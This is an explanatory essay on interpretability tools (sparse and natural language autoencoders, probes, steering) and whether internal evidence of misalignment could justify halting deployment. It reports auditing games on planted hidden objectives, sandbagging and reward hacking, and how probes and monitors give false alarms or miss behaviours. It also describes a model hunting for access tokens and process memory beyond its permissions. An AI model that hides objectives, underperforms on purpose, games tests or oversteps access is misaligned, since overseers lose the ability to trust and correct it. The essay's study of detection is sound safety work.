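# Interpretability findings of misalignment as grounds for halting or slowing AI deployment

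## What an internal finding of misalignment is and what it would have to bring about

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. Today it mainly studies large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hopes to use interpretability to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model is doing. The most serious problem of this kind would be a *misaligned objective*, a goal that steers a model's behaviour across situations and that its developers did not intend. An *internal finding* of misalignment is a claim about a model's goals, beliefs or intentions that rests on its internal numbers and not only on its outputs. *Behavioural evidence* comes from what a model writes or does, including its written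 reasoning. It is an open question whether an internal finding would lead anyone to halt or slow a model's deployment.

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model. The model has behaved well in every test: it refuses dangerous requests, admits its mistakes, and passes up the opportunities for sabotage that testers leave it. Then an interpretability researcher notices that one component of the model's internal state, which her team has labelled "concealing intentions from overseers", is strongly active whenever the model does safety research but inactive when it writes web pages. The model's safety research looks sound. Interpreting her finding requires knowing how the team arrived at that label.

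### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain. Activations change with every input, while the model's *weights* are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations can represent things the prompt never mentions. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, some pattern in its activations stands for Texas.

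A concept in a model corresponds better to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, than to a single neuron. The model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and the concepts overlap, so neurons do not each track just one. A *feature* is a direction or component of this sort that tracks a concept people can name.

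The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\|W_i\|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

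This training produces features without names. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI researchers that a label can predict a unit's activity well and still capture only something correlated with what the unit does. "Concealing intentions from overseers" is a label of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found features with comparable labels in Claude 3 Sonnet, including secrecy, treacherous turns, and "biding time / hiding strength". The passages that most strongly activated the last feature included lines about people waiting years for revenge.

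To build a *probe*, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects labelled examples (say, activations from honest and dishonest answers) and fits a simple classifier to separate them. Probes take little compute to run, but each one needs its own dataset. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once, so probes may also need to be more complex than they used to be.

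*Steering* tests such readings by adding or removing a feature's direction during a run and observing how the output changes. In the Dallas example, Anthropic researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their account of the feature had been wrong, the model would probably not have given that answer. When Templeton and colleagues forced the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can produce concealment when researchers push it far beyond its normal range, but not what it does at ordinary strength.

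### Descriptions in plain language

An *activation verbalizer* is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Some, known as *activation oracles*, answer questions about an activation. *Natural language autoencoders* describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and presented them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

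A natural language autoencoder has two parts, each built from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ in the slot where a word would normally go and writes a few snippets of text. The reconstructor (AR) receives only that text and produces an estimate of $h$. Training reduces the average of $\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2$. In the finished versions, the reconstructions recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

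One demonstration used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had some causal connection to what the model wrote next.

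But the formula rewards only reconstruction. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, it does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The text is readable because both halves first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and training penalizes drift from that style. The descriptions also contain inventions. In the couplet case, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics are right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers 24%. Readers can check claims of that sort against the transcript, but they cannot check claims about a model's motives this way.

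Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the test itself, which scores a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic vocabulary and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to the vocabulary may be enough to pick out the activation. The claim about the model's choice is scored only by how it changes the reconstructed vector, so a false account of the motive could score just as well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Chalnev built a similar system. Its descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which he took mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder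 that was given a head start made of implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In an artificial setting with known ground truth, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the autoencoder's two halves developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction suffered only slightly, which counts against a private code in their own systems. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method. That is sensible advice, but Šekrst and Geld make the good point that nobody has an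 independent method for confirming hidden goals in a real model. They worry that a regulator would treat a description as testimony, or its absence as exoneration. If the team in the hypothetical ran a verbalizer and read "hiding the plan from supervisors", the description would make their finding more vivid but not much more secure.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The philosopher David Chalmers supplies a useful vocabulary here. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates concepts from propositions, and propositions from attitudes such as belief and desire. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the model believes, wants or merely supposes. Applied to the hypothetical, "the model is concealing its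 intentions" could mean any of the following:

1. **Representation.** The model represents the concept of concealing intentions from overseers.
2. **Episode.** In one particular run, the model uses that concept in working out how to conceal something.
3. **Disposition.** The model tends to conceal things under certain conditions, including conditions nobody has tried.
4. **Standing objective.** The model has a goal that persists across situations, and concealment serves it.

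Finding that a model represents deception is almost worthless as evidence that the model is dangerous. Models train on many stories of betrayal and a good deal of writing about deceptive AI, and a model that lacked the concept of deception could not help anyone study it. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature representing dangerous AI may be active while a model generates text explaining that its training made it harmless.

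An episode of misalignment requires the concept to affect the model's behavior. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, because the descriptions of its internal states referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, not before.

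Dispositions pose a different kind of difficulty, because they concern what the model would do in other circumstances. Chalmers locates a network's currently active states in its activations and its dispositional states in its weights, so a snapshot of activations is only indirect evidence of a disposition. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar difficulty in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether a description of its activations revealed if it would have answered differently without the mark. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their refinements to the method helped. They suggest that activations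 may carry little information about counterfactual behaviour.

A disposition to deceive also does not imply a purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast an opossum playing dead, which is a reflex, with a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation, especially what the model believes about its audience, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

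The clearest example of a standing objective is one that Anthropic planted on purpose. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a *reward model*, the automated judge that developers use in training. This single hidden objective produced dozens of habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An investigator could not have worked out the next habit from a list of the others but could have predicted it from the objective, which is why the objective matters much more than all the observed behaviours together.

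A halt requires evidence of at least a disposition, and if the evidence is entirely internal, it will usually have to show a standing objective. If representation were enough, every capable model would have to be halted. A developer can investigate an episode and often fix it. If a disposition has a narrow trigger, the developer can try to train it away or block the trigger. Both remedies may fail against a standing objective, because a model that pursues its own goal may have reason to behave well in tests and keep concealing the goal after retraining. However, a disposition towards catastrophic harm under common conditions would justify a halt without evidence of an objective. The researcher in the hypothetical has good evidence of representation and a hint of an episode, but she is far from showing an objective.

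### What a developer could do about it

A halt means stopping or withholding a model's deployment or training, and there are several milder responses. The table lists the options roughly in order of how disruptive they are, along with the minimum a finding would have to support for each to make sense.

| Response | What it would involve | What the finding would have to support |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | Staff steer the feature and build new scenarios | Representation in a suspicious place |
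| Retraining | The developer changes data or rewards and repeats its tests | Recurring episodes with a suspected cause |
| Limited release | Only vetted customers get the model, or it stays away from safety research | A disposition that certain uses trigger |
| Delayed release | The launch waits for an explanation | A plausible disposition with unknown triggers |
| Withdrawal | Customers lose a model they already rely on | A disposition to serious harm, or a standing objective |
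| Stop to training | The developer also freezes the model's successors | An objective that the training method itself seems to produce |
| Industry-wide slowdown | Competitors stop too | Signs that other developers' methods produce similar objectives |

The order is not strict. A short delay can be less of a burden than a large retraining run, and a limited release is a small burden if the developer expected few customers at first anyway. Developers also limit releases for other reasons. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview only with select partners because of cybersecurity concerns, which relate to the model's capabilities rather than its goals. The hypothetical feature plainly justifies more tests. It may also justify a short delay if the tests cannot finish before the launch date.

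Any stronger response depends on several steps. The method has to be able to detect a hidden objective if one exists. The researcher then has to rule out innocent explanations, and the remaining evidence has to make misalignment substantially more probable. She has to convince executives who have never examined a model's activations and who see a product that behaves well. The company has to accept the loss or have committed in advance to accepting it. Otherwise, a regulator needs evidence that meets a legal standard. Even then, competitors and rival states may carry on. Throughout this process, the developer can also cite a clean result from the same tools as an argument for release, or use them to try to repair the model without warning anyone else.

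If, for illustration, each of six steps had an independent 70% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 12% of the time. The steps are not independent, however, because nearly all of them would be easier with clear evidence of a standing objective and harder with an ambiguous label on a feature.

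## How well hidden objectives can be found inside a model

A developer can act on a hidden objective only if its tools can find it. To measure how well these tools work, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. They can deliberately train an objective into a model, then give the model to investigators who do not know what the objective is, an exercise called an *auditing game*.

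### Four teams and one planted objective

The best-documented game used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described above, which does whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers gave the model this objective. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, then trained Haiku on model-written documents that presented the errors as real. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a variant of the same model, the documents described a fictitious Oxford paper, and some of the errors were harmful, including a bias against telling users to see a doctor.

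Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 errors. The researchers held back the other five as a test, and the model exploited errors it had never practised exploiting. Only the model's belief about reward models links these behaviours, so the result is good evidence that the training produced an objective and not just 47 separate habits. The model readily disclosed the objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal why it behaved as it did.

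Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours, then asked them to identify its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers as if it were making private notes, and it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. But the team without the training data failed, and the three teams that identified the objective and the 52 errors did so by finding the small set of training documents that described them. They could then read the full list or ask the model for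 it.

The fastest success came from a researcher using a sparse autoencoder, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", browsed the features that became active, and reached the incriminating documents in 90 minutes. But finding the documents did not require looking inside the model. Anthropic then typed the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and found them equally well, because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving.

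The autoencoder did better in a follow-up test of explaining odd behaviour, such as a model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for the recipe only turns up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could show that they caused the chocolate to appear, which a text search cannot do. However, the auditor had to notice the odd behaviour first, and Anthropic concluded that its work had not settled whether interpretability is useful in real audits.

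### An automated auditor without the training data

Relying on training data is a serious weakness because, as Anthropic points out, the data responsible for a real misaligned objective may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data to find. Sparse autoencoders also depended on the data, though less obviously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier, automated version of the game in which AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the fictitious documents and failed with one that wasn't.

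Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. They gave it different combinations of tools: conversation with the target, sparse autoencoder features, verbal descriptions of activations, and searches of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report won only if it showed that the target knew its habits exploited documented reward-model errors.

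Anthropic reports that an auditor given descriptions of activations but no training data found the target model's hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions across the response, and found phrases about known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the target's habits.

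When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictitious documents, it did well with a plain search, and the descriptions didn't improve its results. The descriptions did help when it could also search the later training data. It did worse overall with that extra data, because it treated that data as the source of the problem and mostly searched there.

Without training data, the auditor succeeded at least four times as often as the baseline, but it still failed in 85% or more of its runs. The choice of layer also depended on prior knowledge of the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth they used for Claude Opus 4.6 in their general tests of the method,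 mentioned individual biases but not reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

### What plain questioning already reveals

The semantic search result illustrates a wider problem. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, complain that many interpretability papers do not rigorously compare their methods with alternatives. If an auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model, then success with an internal tool is little evidence of the tool's value. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder* and present a benchmark designed to remove it.

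Researchers trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on unrelated facts. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second AI system applied the guessed rule to 90 new cases, and the score was how often its answers matched the model's.

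The most that a tool can add has a simple limit. Let $D$ be the observed answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's answer beyond the information the auditor already has. If the model's explanation is complete and honest, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help the auditor. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Zhong and colleagues measured.

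| What the agent received | No explanation training | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Answers and the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Honest explanations from the model helped more than any internal tool, and misleading ones were slightly worse than no explanation. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output, raised scores by about four or five points when the model's own account was missing or false. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit. Relevance patching raised scores by about ten points when only three answers were observed instead of ten, so internal access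 helped most when outside evidence was scarce. For rules that used four facts, every method scored around 60% or less, not much better than guessing.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the tools failed on a model that decides whether to buy a car. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the *logit lens*, which converts intermediate activations into guesses about the next word, it explained only 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens was detecting that the model represented a fact rather than that the model used it. Similarly, a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

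In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested richer behaviours in a larger model. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

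With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without examining the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts that pushed the target out of its usual role, for instance by making it write the user's side of a conversation. Tools that examined internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training not to confess. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Where the training not to confess was stronger, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

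Two cases help explain this average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance suggested what to ask. Other tools did better: activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompting tools in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder surfaced features about programming-contest formats, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use what a tool finds the *tool-to-agent gap*, and they think it may narrow as investigators improve.

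The experiments support using internal access mainly when the model does not explain its behavior or explains it falsely, the training data is unavailable, and the tool detects how the model uses a concept. A developer would worry about a hidden objective in roughly these conditions. But the gains from internal access were modest, and better prompting often achieved more.

### How often auditors accuse a clean model

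Every model in the Anthropic games and in AuditBench had something hidden to find. A researcher deciding whether to recommend a halt doesn't know whether her model does, so she needs to know how often her methods would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. AuditBench's scoring doesn't measure this, because an investigator that made nine false accusations and one true one still counted as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues did find, however, that steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to misalignment the models did not have. The investigator then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

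*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, did include clean models. It examined *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. Sandbagging is a behaviour rather than an objective, but the auditors' problem is similar. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that did not. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes for deception, then another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the auditors gave each model.

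| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |

In the first phase, the auditors wrongly flagged all three clean models and were right only about Oak. They also said they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, they judged two of the five models correctly but still flagged two clean ones. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original for reference and knew it was clean, but they still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable.

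The game was deliberately made hard for the auditors. The other team had given two of the clean models strange but harmless habits, such as piling up double negatives. The rules also required at least 90% confidence for a correct accusation, which probably inflated the numbers. In an easier practice game, where the clean models had no such habits, the auditors accused none of them and caught one of the two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues do not offer an error rate, since each game had only three clean models and there was a single team of auditors. But the contrast between the games suggests that false accusations depend heavily on how strangely a clean model behaves. Real models can behave strangely too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced to faulty training data.

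Most of the false accusations came from transcripts and prompts. In the first phase, the deception probes clearly and correctly flagged Cedar when the auditors were about to recommend it for deployment. But the auditors could not establish that the probes were detecting deception, and they saw that double negatives triggered them in other models. They therefore gave the probes little weight, and the internal evidence against Cedar did not change anyone's decision.

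The auditors finally caught Cedar by fine-tuning it on one correct answer, after which its scores jumped. But the same treatment also raised Baobab's score on a science test by ten points, and the auditors kept wrongly accusing it. Sparse autoencoders were used only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. They revealed some suspicious features, but Taylor and colleagues could not say whether the auditors would have avoided false accusations with them.

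### Planted objectives and objectives that arise by themselves

All these results concern behaviours that somebody put into a model, and such behaviours are probably easier to find. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, according to work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. A tool may therefore detect traces of the fine-tuning, and an objective that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such traces.

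The objective in Anthropic's game was also described in documents the target was trained on, which is why the verbalizer could produce a phrase like "known reward model biases." An objective that developed from thousands of slightly mistaken rewards might have no such documents behind it and no ready name, and Anthropic warns that auditors cannot count on finding a small set of data that explains everything. The auditors in the game also knew that something was wrong with the model, which gave them a reason to keep searching that a team checking a product with no apparent problems would not have.

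However, planted behaviours are not always easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without any written reasoning that could give them away. A model that came to sandbag by accident, or that worked out a strategy in its reasoning, might be easier to catch, but it might be harder if it adapted to the investigation. Even within AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If the training method makes that much difference, whether a behaviour is planted or natural could easily matter as much.

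Defenders of these experiments reply that scoring an auditor requires a known answer, which only planted objectives have. Zhong and colleagues add that failure in an easy, artificial setting is still informative, because a method that performs poorly there is unlikely to work in a real audit. This seems right, and it makes the failures in these experiments more informative than the successes, provided the artificial setting really is easier. That is plausible for Pando's simple rules but doubtful for the sandbagging game, where one team was trying to defeat the other.

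Some smaller faults that arose naturally can be checked, such as the Russian replies, which researchers eventually traced to the training examples that caused them. As Šekrst and Geld pointed out, there is no such check yet for hidden goals that arise naturally, so a developer who reports one will have to defend the finding with success rates measured on objectives that other researchers wrote down in advance.

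## Innocent explanations for a feature that looks like a bad goal

When researchers find a suspicious feature in a model that nobody has tampered with, they have no known answer to check their interpretation against. They can only list what else might produce the same activity and test each explanation against the possibility of a misaligned objective. There are at least seven innocent explanations, and several can be true at once. Confirming one removes the feature as evidence that the model is dangerous, but does not show that the model is safe.

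### The topic of the text

A feature may simply mark what a text is about. A deception feature will probably be active on any spy novel, fraud report or paper on AI safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met this problem when they used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. As a control, they examined 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, where they expected no such signs. They found signs in two, and both were conversations about designing tests.

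Anthropic had to filter out such false alarms when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. According to the model's system card (April 2026), Anthropic tracked features for concepts such as deception and flagged any transcript in which a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a reference set. A system based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff read the most worrying of the rest. If the reference set was typical, about one ordinary transcript in a hundred would cross the threshold for each feature, so a flag alone is weak evidence of a bad goal.

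Researchers can test whether a feature responds to a topic rather than reflecting a bad goal by comparing *matched contexts*, which keep the topic fixed and vary whether the model has a reason to act badly. For example, they might have a model summarise a paper about hiding mistakes, then give it a task in which it has made a mistake and could hide it. If the feature is equally active in both, it is probably responding to the topic. If it is active only in the second, the topic explanation is less likely, but the two prompts will also differ in ways the researchers did not think of, and the feature could be responding to one of those differences.

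### A character the model is voicing

To write a scene in which a butler plans a poisoning, a model has to represent the butler's plan. In the fiction that Anthropic's filter discarded, the feature likewise became active when a character invoked the concept. Researchers can test this explanation by asking for the same scene with an honest butler, then giving the model a comparable task to do as itself. If the feature represented only the character's goal, it should no longer be active, whereas a standing objective of the model's should still activate it.

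However, the assistant is also a kind of character, and Anthropic calls it one in the system card. A model that slips into the role of a scheming AI while it has access to real files could do the same damage as one with scheming goals of its own. This explanation is therefore reassuring only if the model drops the role when its actions have real consequences.

### A suspected test

Features for manipulation can also be active because the model recognises that someone is trying to manipulate it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to use it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A researcher who only searched the descriptions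 for "manipulate" would count this as a bad sign, even though the tester was manipulating the model.

If the feature is active because the model suspects a test, it should activate less as the situation becomes more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Signs that the model recognised a test fell or stayed level in all eleven, though several differences were within noise. In automated audits, Anthropic found some sign of test awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns. The figure was about 0.3% in ordinary real-world coding sessions.

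Šekrst and Geld object that such comparisons cannot separate a belief about being tested from a state that only responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, since both would change in the same way. Either would be an innocent explanation for the feature, but a belief about being tested could also weaken the behavioural evidence that the model is safe, because the model's good behaviour might depend on that belief. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more with misuse.

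### Features that act as brakes

A feature for bad behaviour does not necessarily promote that behaviour, though researchers naturally assume it does. The Mythos Preview system card contains a clear counterexample. In one coding session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no credentials for signing. When the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the file system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals throughout the session and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory.

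Anthropic reran the session with the feature turned up or down. Turning it down reduced the credential search, as expected. The model never considered reading the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. But turning the feature up moderately also suppressed the search. The model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue, at steering strengths well below those that garble its output. Other features linked to deception and rule-breaking showed the same pattern. In some settings, turning a feature up moderately made the bad behaviour more common, and turning it up further reversed the effect.

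Anthropic interprets such features as encoding both an action and its wrongness. On this interpretation, a weakly active feature makes the action more likely by representing it, but when the feature is strongly active, the representation of wrongness triggers a refusal. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was weak, though, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

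At its natural strength, the brake was too weak to stop the model from looking for credentials, so it does not clear the model in this case. But the brake does show that a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. In the same investigation, steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who trained a model to suppress every feature with an alarming name might also remove some of its inhibitions.

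Researchers have to steer in both directions and at several strengths to identify a brake, including strengths that occur in the model without steering. They also need *control directions*, because any strong enough steering can change what a model does. Anthropic took its controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If a control direction has the same effect as the suspicious feature, the feature's meaning probably isn't responsible for that effect.

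Even well-controlled steering doesn't establish what kind of state the researchers have found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hinted in Opus 4.6's instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then steered it as they had in the rhyming couplet, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The model gave more odd numbers than when steered in a random direction, which they took as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may work like an extra line in the prompt announcing a penalty. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

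### A label that is wrong or too broad

In another coding session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a script that switched off permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then left a gap in the script with a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. As it wrote this plan, several features related to secrecy became active. But the comment told the user exactly what to do, and the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong, which would make "secrecy" a misleading name for them.

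A feature can also respond to several unrelated things. For example, double negatives triggered the deception probes in the sandbagging game. People can easily miss both faults because the passages they use to name a feature may all illustrate just one of its meanings.

The remedy is to predict new cases. Before measuring the feature's activity, the team writes down how active it should be on passages that separate the possible labels: an open workaround, a secret workaround, and a secret that breaks no rule, such as a surprise party. In a more demanding test, the team uses the feature to predict behaviour. If it marks an intention to conceal, its activity early in a run should help to forecast whether the final report will leave something out. A label that describes only a correlate of what the feature represents can still pass this test, and an objective that affects behaviour only in rare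 circumstances will provide few predictions to check.

### Descriptions that a verbalizer invents

Verbalizers often *confabulate*, producing fluent details with no basis. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the original text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example from a Qwen model, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

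The descriptions still carried information. A second model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues attribute both results to training that rewards only reconstruction. When they retrained the method on three open models, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so the increase may not be universal.

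These percentages show that a description can be fluent, specific and useful for prediction while most of its checkable details are wrong. They do not measure how often verbalizers are wrong about a model's motives. A correct description of an unstated plan would also count as unsupported, because the plan would not be in the text.

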